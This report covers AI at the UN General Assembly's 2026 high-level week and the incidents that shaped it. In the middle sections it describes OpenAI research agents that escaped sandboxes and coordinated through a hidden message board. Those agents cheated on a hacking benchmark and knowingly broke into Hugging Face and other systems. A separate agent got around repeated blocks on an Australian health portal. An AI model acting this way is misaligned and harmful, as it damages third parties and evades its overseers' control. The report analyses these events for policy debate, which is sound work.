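# Artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly's high-level week, September 2026

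## The UN bodies involved and the AI incidents before the week

From 18 to 28 September 2026, heads of state and government met in New York for the high-level week of the 81st United Nations General Assembly. Delegations mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in 128 of their 194 statements, compared with five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. During the same period, twenty countries and the European Commission called for control of the most advanced AI models, France brought the subject to the UN Security Council, and the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication on AI incidents.

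Recent events explain part of this attention. In July, AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's servers. While the leaders were in New York, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI system had also got into a government health database.

### What the Assembly and the Security Council can do

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss almost any international question, but its resolutions are recommendations that governments do not have to follow, except on internal business such as the budget. The Assembly can also create bodies, which has been its main way of acting on AI so far. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, it founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), which assesses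 evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments.

The Security Council is much smaller, with fifteen members, and much more powerful. When it finds a threat to international peace, it can make decisions that bind every UN member, including sanctions, and can authorize the use of force. It used its binding power on dangerous technology in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. Since the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, a binding Council rule on AI would need the consent of the two governments with the most to lose from it. Holding a meeting is far easier because the veto does not apply to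 procedural decisions. The country that holds the Council's monthly presidency, which was France in September 2026, also has a large say over the agenda.

Delegations decide little during the high-level week. Its main event is the general debate, a series of prepared speeches, one from each delegation, with no vote at the end. In 2026 it ran from 22 to 28 September under the presidency of Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh. The United Nations' *General Assembly High-level Week 2026* lists seven other official events, on subjects that include sea level rise, pandemics and nuclear weapons. None was about AI, which came up instead in the speeches, at a Council meeting and in announcements that governments timed for the week.

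Governments time announcements this way because of who attends. The United Nations' *From global challenges to collective action* (2026) describes the week as global diplomacy's largest annual gathering. Some 130 heads of state and government had signed up to speak, though AsiaOne's *World leaders meet at UN as their planet grapples with war* (2026) also noted that Vladimir Putin and Narendra Modi stayed at home and Xi Jinping sent a vice president.

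### Frontier AI, AI agents and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The Center on International Cooperation uses a similar definition, the most advanced models currently available, but this leaves out models that companies have not released. Companies train and test models for months before releasing them, and they never release some. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased.

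An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using computers and other tools itself. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which respond to a question or an instruction. An agent asked to compile figures on health spending will typically run searches, open files, write and run small programs, and try another method when one fails. Most of an agent's commercial value comes from this persistence, which was also the problem in both of the incidents below.

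Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. A common form is reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, one stage of training, a model receives a numerical reward for completing tasks, and it may learn to get the reward in a way nobody wanted, such as looking up the answers to a test.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it much more broadly, as humans being unable to "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under this definition, people may stop a system once and still have reason to doubt that they control it.

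### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents had run from start to finish, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. When its staff gave the attack log to leading commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run.

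Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a first notice that the agents were its own. By the end of July it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to it. On 26 August, OpenAI published its fullest public account, a long technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research published their own report the same day.

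OpenAI says the trouble began in May, when it was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. They got round both restrictions and turned a piece of internal infrastructure into a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the managers who dealt with it did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, and testing resumed.

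By 8 July the agents had built a new one. Within a few days they were inside Hugging Face, and between 13 and 19 July they also got into OpenAI's research network, where they gained full administrator access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI's staff found the activity on 19 July after a security alert, and the next day they connected it with Hugging Face's announcement.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Agents that got stuck searched outside services for solutions. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a model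 had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents also did not act as a single entity. OpenAI published extracts from their written reasoning, and in some of these an agent describes the attack as probably unauthorised but carries on. One agent paused over whether the attack was authorised, then continued after another agent posted a "go" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board and declined to take part.

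OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. The agents also gained a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that they reached four accounts. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

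Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. This is probably the most important negative finding, because other developers build on those files and a corrupted one could have spread widely. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited, but early accounts somewhat understated what had happened. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned "several credentials", whereas OpenAI's timeline from August describes agents collecting credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services from machines in four regions.

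OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred and called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It conceded that the tests had run without safeguards it applies to its public products and without the automated monitoring it used on many other internal runs. The company estimates that its current monitoring, if switched on, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has kept updating, OpenAI ranks the intrusion as the most severe case of its kind it has found among its models.

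### What kind of failure it was

On 21 September, the day before the general debate opened, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which was about this incident. The brief lists its main sources as the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel therefore relied on evidence that others had gathered, most of it from the company at fault. It published the brief as an advance unedited version so that it would be out while leaders were in New York.

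According to the Panel, researchers had long held that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system do so. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that over the summer all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practice. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, better security may only help for a while, since a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel therefore takes no assurance about future incidents from the fact that this one ended when OpenAI intervened.

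The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it presented the case as a warning about one possible route to such an outcome. It reviewed practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations and left the choice to governments. In the week the Security Council was due to discuss AI, the Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company can cross borders and no single country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

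The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes this reading and denies that any agent went "rogue". He argues that ExploitGym exists to make AI systems hack, so a system that hacked during it was doing what its makers had built it to do, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. The security researchers whose views Constantin collected considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that this draws attention away from an existing remedy, holding companies liable. They also object to the choice of this incident for a first brief and to the Panel's lack of transparency about how it works.

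Much in OpenAI's account supports these critics. After the incident, the company built a test of how often its models compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. Running a test unmonitored, failing to act on a warning in May and resuming after a botched clean-up are all management failures, which can be explained without a theory of machine goals.

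Newport's stronger claim is harder to support. The agents' task was to exploit a designated piece of software, not to break into an unrelated company, and some of them noted that difference in their reasoning before going ahead. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that fed into the model responsible, so something in the training was encouraging this behaviour well before any security lapse gave the agents an opening.

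The criticism of the Panel seems to be more about emphasis than substance. The Panel did name the security lapses, and the aviation-style practices it reviewed are hardly computational fixes. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the cause matters. If it was mainly lax management, existing law may address much of the problem, but if training reliably produces agents that hide their actions, even a careful company could have the same kind of incident.

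### The Australian health statistics portal

On 23 September (24 September in Australia), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website in June. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, belongs to the agency Services Australia and publishes spending and other figures from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to gather information on public spending on medicine. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which found a way around the blocks.

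The agent opened both public and non-public files and wrote to an internal server, but the evidence so far suggests that the direct harm was slight. Albanese said that the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information and saw no wider compromise of the agency's network. The forensic work, which the Australian Signals Directorate was assisting, was not finished, he said. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

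Albanese was angrier about the delay. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November make it possible to follow the sequence closely, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lays it out:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then enters the Medicare portal |
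| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office |

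OpenAI sent the first notice twelve weeks after the intrusion and four weeks after it had recorded the incident. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. The documents also show a delay within the Australian government. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived, and by then some officials were worried that OpenAI would go public first.

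OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the aftermath in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It said the model was for internal use only and, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported, lacked the safeguards of its public products. Albanese responded that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the matter came out. In early October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

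The extent of the intrusion is not fully clear. In its apology, OpenAI referred to government "websites" in the plural, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Albanese said his government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, a difficult question because no person chose to break in, and on whether to involve the federal police. He set up a taskforce to review the response and said its lessons would inform planned legislation on AI standards. Information Age expects a bill in 2027.

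The Australian case did far less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may be more troubling. Newport's explanation, that a hacking test will produce hacking, does not fit it, because nobody had asked this agent to attack anything. The agent had a dull research assignment of the kind companies now give agents every day, and it treated a refusal as an obstacle. The episode also supports what Tucker and colleagues say about corporate conduct, since the Australian government's strongest complaint was about a company's failure to communicate.

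### The warnings before the opening

Albanese's disclosure came too late to affect the mood in which leaders travelled to New York, which the Hugging Face intrusion had already shaped. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* records what followed over the summer: an appeal by employees of AI laboratories on 28 July, questions from the US Congress, a pledge by the industry, disclosures from two other laboratories, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, is not a neutral observer. It has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and believes it could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. But it too accepts that the incidents so far have caused no significant damage.

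By September, calls to slow the development of frontier AI were growing, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that some came from within the industry. In August, OpenAI had paused some of its training and written that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed". This statement applied only to OpenAI, which would itself decide when pacing was needed.

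António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up this weakness at a press conference on 16 September, six days before the general debate. He named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Since the list includes inequality, he was evidently using "existential" more loosely than AI safety researchers, who usually mean human extinction or something about as final. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that AI took up nearly half of his remarks, in a year of wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He granted that AI has enormous potential in health, education and climate policy, and said that its development may be moving faster than people's understanding of the risks. He argued that voluntary pauses will not work if only a few countries observe them.

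## What leaders said about AI in the general debate

Closing the general debate on 28 September, Khalilur Rahman said that 128 of 194 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. He added that more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) and Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) both report his figures, but neither explains how the delegations were counted, so it is unclear whether one passing reference to AI was enough for a delegation to be included.

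The number is still informative because each government gets one speech a year in this debate, and one that uses part of it to discuss AI presumably thinks the subject matters or that others expect to hear about it. The speakers were also senior. Rahman counted 113 heads of state and government, and most of the rest were ministers or vice-presidents.

But the number of mentions doesn't measure agreement. The 128 include US President Donald Trump, who used his speech to reject international control of AI, as well as leaders who asked for it. They also include Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose speech of roughly 25 minutes made headlines for something other than AI, as the title of Meduza's *‘Putin is patient zero. He must be stopped’* (2026) suggests.

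Starting the comparison in 2022 also makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Leaders spoke that year two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 AI was already a familiar subject, and Digital Watch, which summarises UN debates, recorded Guterres, Kazakhstan, Brazil and South Korea discussing it on the opening day. Rahman's comparison skips the 2023, 2024 and 2025 debates, so it cannot show how much of the increase followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

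The UN's news service identified control, accountability and equitable access as the main concerns in the speeches. Guterres raised all three on the first morning.

### Guterres's last opening address

Guterres spoke on 22 September, just before the debate opened. It was his last such address, since his second term ends on 31 December. He built it around "four great tests of power", which ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) lists as war and peace, the climate, AI, and the concentration of wealth. He said power is moving from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals, and from humans to machines.

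Guterres said that territory, industry and finance once determined the balance of power, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do so now. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, quotes him calling this new power "highly-concentrated" and saying that it was racing ahead of people's ability to understand its consequences. He has made versions of this argument since at least 2017, when he told the Assembly that AI had "spectacular" potential but could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to a timeline in UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. By 2026, he said, the technology's developers had begun sounding the alarm too.

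In the passage, Guterres mainly argued that the danger is "technology without accountability" rather than technology itself. He meant powerful systems that nobody oversees and decisions that nobody can examine. His view sounds closer to that of Tucker and colleagues, who blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on corporate conduct, than to that of the UN's own Scientific Panel. The Panel had raised the possibility that current training methods produce agents that hide what they do. If that is right, a fully accountable company could still have a dangerous system.

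Guterres compared the task to the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation because they shared an interest in avoiding catastrophe. The comparison supports his main point well, that governments can cooperate on safety without trusting each other, but it fits less well with his own point about private power. Governments owned the nuclear arsenals and could make promises about them, whereas companies build the leading AI systems. OpenAI's own managers didn't notice the agents' message board, so the US government could hardly have told the Chinese government about it.

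He also warned against what he called the Great Fracture, a division of the world into two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) reports this as a general argument about world order, but it also applies to AI, because two blocs that build their AI systems separately would have fewer chances to learn from each other's accidents.

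The UN chief's speech was well received, though perhaps not because of AI. Delegates gave sustained applause to his lines on a two-state solution for Israelis and Palestinians, making polluters pay and reforming international institutions, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026).

### Control: machines that decide whom to kill

Leaders used the word "control" for two separate worries. Some feared that people could lose control of frontier AI, the subject of the twenty-country Call launched the day before the debate. Others feared that armies would let machines decide whom to kill.

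Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Guterres has adopted campaigners' term for them, "killer robots". He told the Assembly that they "must have no place in our future" and that life-and-death decisions "must never be surrendered to machines". Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* reported that he had already called for a ban in July, when he described AI-controlled weapons as "morally repugnant".

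Zelenskyy, whose country had been at war for four and a half years, spoke the next day. He saw a real possibility that AI, and not only people, would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "we need peace before we reach that point". According to the headline of РБК-Україна's *Зеленський* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he warned that this could happen as early as the following year. War gives both sides a reason to hand over decisions, because a drone that can finish an attack on its own is still useful after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

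By some accounts, armies have already passed that point. Semafor says that fully autonomous weapons are in use and that Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. ABC News describes a Russian drone that seemed to act autonomously in August 2026. Zelenskyy was therefore warning about a technology that his own army had reportedly been among the first to use. But he may have meant something larger than a single drone choosing its target, such as AI directing whole operations, and his words fit that reading better.

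Semafor cites two defenders of autonomous weapons. A roboticist argues that they kill less indiscriminately than frightened human soldiers, and a philosopher said in 2022 that robots would spare young people the moral burden of fighting. Evidence could in principle settle the roboticist's claim, but it would probably not answer Guterres's objection. He says the decision to take a life must "remain forever human", so he would presumably object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

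In an earlier UN vote, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria tabled with 30 co-sponsors, 5 opposed it and 8 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign. The resolution stresses the importance of the human role in the use of force. It also notes Guterres's call for negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but noting the call does not start those negotiations. A vote is better evidence of what governments want than a count of mentions, since each government has to take a side.

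The issue came up again in Geneva on 16 November, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful or indiscriminate weapons. Speaking by video, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Although a large majority of governments were on record in support, negotiations had still not begun eight weeks after the high-level week. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up the rest.

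### Accountability: who gets to check the models

French President Emmanuel Macron made the most developed argument about oversight. He said every region should have its own computing power, large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) and AI industry, and should be able to independently scrutinise the systems it uses. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him calling for "the capacity to audit these models" so that countries do not have to depend on "a handful of private actors". Auditing a model means having outsiders test what it can do and whether it behaves as its developer claims.

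The summer's events give this argument some support. Hugging Face's staff could use AI to analyse the attack on their company only because they could run a model themselves. The Australian government depended on an email from OpenAI to learn of the intrusion into its portal.

Yet Macron's two proposals are less closely connected than he suggested. Computing power and skilled engineers would help a region test models, but even with a French model, auditors could inspect an American one only if its developer cooperated or a law compelled it to. Macron also acknowledged that a global race to build frontier models was under way and said that France intended to take part. Another competitor may reduce dependence on those now ahead, but it also adds one more party to any agreement to slow down.

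Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be an "unforgivable historical omission". The Panel's first brief partly supports his criticism, because the Panel had to rely largely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. Macron also objected to concentrated power, but he wanted more countries to have the means to build and inspect AI, while Lula wanted public rules for the firms that already dominate it.

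In his closing remarks, Rahman singled out a line from one of the speeches: "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy. No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility." This principle is hard to dispute. Officials who use an AI system to decide who receives a benefit, for example, should remain answerable for the decision. But the line does not explain how a citizen could hold them accountable when neither can see how the system reached its result.

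### Equitable access and the "new divide"

Rahman, who is from Bangladesh, said AI governance must attend to the needs of developing countries and "prevent a new divide", in which a few countries and companies control technologies that shape everyone's future. The phrase echoes the older "digital divide" between people with and without good access to computers and the internet. Guterres also asked that developing countries not miss out on AI's benefits. According to Rahman, leaders saw great potential for AI in public services, scientific research and access to knowledge, so countries left out would miss a great deal.

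South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, gave this theme more attention than the other leaders whose speeches Xinhua covered. He said that AI could become a core driver of prosperity and sustainable development but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". According to Digital Watch's summary of the 2025 debate, South Korea had similarly warned of a dystopia of polarisation and inequality if governments did not manage AI actively. In 2026 Lee also presented a plan for South Korea to set up a global AI hub, which would bring together international organisations, multilateral development banks, industry and universities to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

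The development banks may be the most practical part of this, because computing infrastructure is expensive and they lend to governments that could not otherwise afford large projects. But South Korea and Brazil already have much more access than the countries with the least. South Korea has a large chip industry, and a hub run by a rich country could serve poorer ones without giving them much influence over the technology.

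Access can mean several things, and a country may have one without the others. Lee was mostly concerned with who benefits from using AI. Macron wanted regions to own the computers and models. Lula complained that companies were bypassing the UN, a concern about who has a say in the rules. A health ministry that downloads a free model such as GLM-5.2, for example, gains no influence over how the developer trains the next version, including what it is trained to refuse.

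Wider access and tighter control also conflict to some extent. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes such models harder to control but also attractive to countries that do not want to depend on a foreign company. Strict limits on the most capable models could preserve the lead of those who already have them. In the summary, Rahman asks for governance that is both human-centred and inclusive, but does not say which aim should give way when they conflict.

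Poorer countries, like richer ones, worried about AI's dangers, and not only about access to it. Liberia's UN ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned that week against letting "today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe", a warning the governments behind the Call could also have made.

### Which speeches asked for something specific

Rahman's count includes both speeches that asked for something and speeches that only mentioned AI. Zelenskyy described a danger, but his remedy was to end the war. Lula demanded regulation but, in Xinhua's account, did not say who should write the rules or what they should require. Lee announced something South Korea would do itself. Macron made a more specific appeal, to build computing power and auditing capacity, and also asked for closer international cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity.

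Guterres made the most proposals. He asked the countries leading in AI to tell one another about new safety risks, work together on testing models, and move towards safeguards that they all apply. He asked all governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. He also said, more as a principle than a proposal, that children must never become "test subjects for unregulated systems".

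Governments could meet the request to share safety information sooner than any other, and observers could tell fairly easily whether they had. Based on the Australian case, a safety report might cover which system was involved, what it entered, when, and how it got around the blocks.

Guterres worded the request on pacing more cautiously. He asked for the conditions that would make slowing down possible, not for a slowdown itself. This makes sense given his argument a week earlier that voluntary pauses fail when only a few countries observe them. But the request is slightly at odds with his claim that the danger lies in missing accountability and not in the technology. If missing accountability were the whole problem, better oversight would be enough and the pace of development would hardly matter.

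In accounts of the speech, none of these requests came with a draft resolution or a deadline. Guterres has no vote in the Assembly, so member states would have to take up his ideas, mostly in the six Main Committees, which do much of the detailed negotiating between October and December. His successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and does not have to share his priorities. By the day he spoke, the Security Council had held three straw polls on eight contenders without producing a clear favourite.

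## The twenty-country call for control of frontier AI models

On 21 September, the day before Guterres made similar requests in his address to the Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call), signed by leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The Call has fewer than 300 words and contains three demands, addressed to companies, governments and UN member states. It binds nobody, including the leaders who signed it, because it is neither a treaty nor a UN resolution.

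### A week of telephone calls

The Call came together in about a week. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

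Støre took the warnings at face value. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview on 16 September, reported that he was already in close contact with other leaders about AI.

At a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, he and Stubb had agreed to lead a joint appeal. The dinner was meant to be about the Arctic. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes hectic phone calls over the following days and a trip by Støre to Canada to discuss the matter with Prime Minister Mark Carney. Støre also spoke to Guterres, who he said welcomed the idea. The twenty governments had only a week to agree on a text, which probably explains why so much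 of the wording is loose.

The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and a third option, and he chose cooperation. The third option is to slow AI development in the Norwegian version of his remarks, which *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) took from the official announcement. It is to withdraw in the Finnish version, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre came a little closer to Amodei, saying that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. The Call mentions pace only when it notes that scientists and executives are worried about it.

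### What the leaders asked of companies

The English text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins with the promise of AI, then mentions systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", evidently referring to the Hugging Face intrusion. One signatory, Anthony Albanese, knew of another such case, the Medicare intrusion, which his office had heard about two days before the launch.

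The leaders then call on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks.

"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but its meaning there is unclear. Testing is normally mandatory because a law requires it, but the Call uses the word in a sentence about protocols that companies are to write for themselves. The leaders may have meant that governments should legislate, but the Call does not say so. A company could satisfy the sentence by making tests compulsory for its own staff, which is a weaker requirement than the mandatory testing described in headlines.

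Companies had made similar promises before. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish how they would assess severe risks and when they would consider those risks intolerable. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had drawn up a voluntary code for developers a year earlier through its Hiroshima process. The European Union's AI Act goes further because it legally requires developers of the most capable models on the EU market to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Compared with the voluntary promises, the Call mostly adds an emphasis on outsiders and their access.

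But the Call doesn't define "qualified" or "sufficient", and in practice the dispute is over what those words mean. An evaluator who can only put questions to the finished product will learn much less than one who can read the model's internal reasoning, examine training records or test a version without its safety filters. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI chose which outside groups would assess its models. The leaders don't say whether a company may still choose its own evaluators, or what happens if an evaluator finds a serious problem a week before release.

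The phrase "pre-deployment" leaves a bigger gap. OpenAI didn't intend to release the models behind the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, so if "deployment" means public release, a rule requiring tests before deployment would have applied to neither case. More testing could even have produced more incidents if it were done as carelessly as OpenAI's was in July. The rule would cover the Australian case if a model counted as deployed once the company's own staff put it to work, but the leaders would have needed to say so explicitly.

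Støre made this part of the Call sound stronger than it is. He told NTB that companies must have routines for internal control and inspection, and be able to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm. The text he signed does not require companies to be able to stop dangerous development, which would have been a useful demand.

### What they asked of governments

Governments and "regional organisations" (among them the EU and the African Union) are to develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including through shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They are also to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

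The verbs here vary in strength. "Further develop and coordinate" describes work that governments were already doing, for example through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI. A government could claim to comply without changing anything. "Ensure" is much firmer because it commits someone to a result. But the leaders named no fund, budget or institution to pay for testing capacity in countries that have none, and when an obligation falls on all governments, each can easily leave it to the others.

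Shared incident reporting is probably the most useful item in the Call, since governments could start it without a treaty or a way to measure a model's abilities. It also addresses the Scientific Panel's point that no single country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. Quickly sharing an Australian report on the Medicare portal might have led other governments to check their own websites for the same behaviour.

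The Call doesn't, however, ask companies to report incidents to governments, which can share only the reports they have. Australia had nothing to share until OpenAI emailed it twelve weeks after the intrusion. The Call also doesn't define a serious incident, set a deadline or say who should receive the reports. A definition matters because a scheme that covered only incidents that caused harm might have missed the Medicare case.

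### The proposed institution

The demand that attracted the most attention is also the most tentatively worded. The leaders call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Verification means that someone other than the developer or its government checks whether a rule about AI is being followed. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty, such as testing or consultation, when a model reaches it. A threshold might concern how well a model can break into protected computer networks or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The institution would presumably call governments together when any developer built a model that reached a threshold.

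Agreeing to "explore" the idea commits a government to very little, since it could explore the idea, drop it and still have complied with the Call. The Call is also addressed to all 193 UN members, 173 of which had not signed it. The General Assembly could create a new body by resolution, as it did with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but the leaders attached no draft resolution and set no deadline.

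Accounts of the launch made the proposal sound firmer than its text. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) omits from its headline that the proposal is to explore such a body, though its comparison with a global body that Anthropic had proposed is fair. According to NTB's summary, which NRK printed, the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which would be a disciplinary power over governments. In the text, a threshold concerns a capability, and crossing it leads to a meeting. Stubb also went beyond the text when he encouraged UN members to act to create international bodies with these powers.

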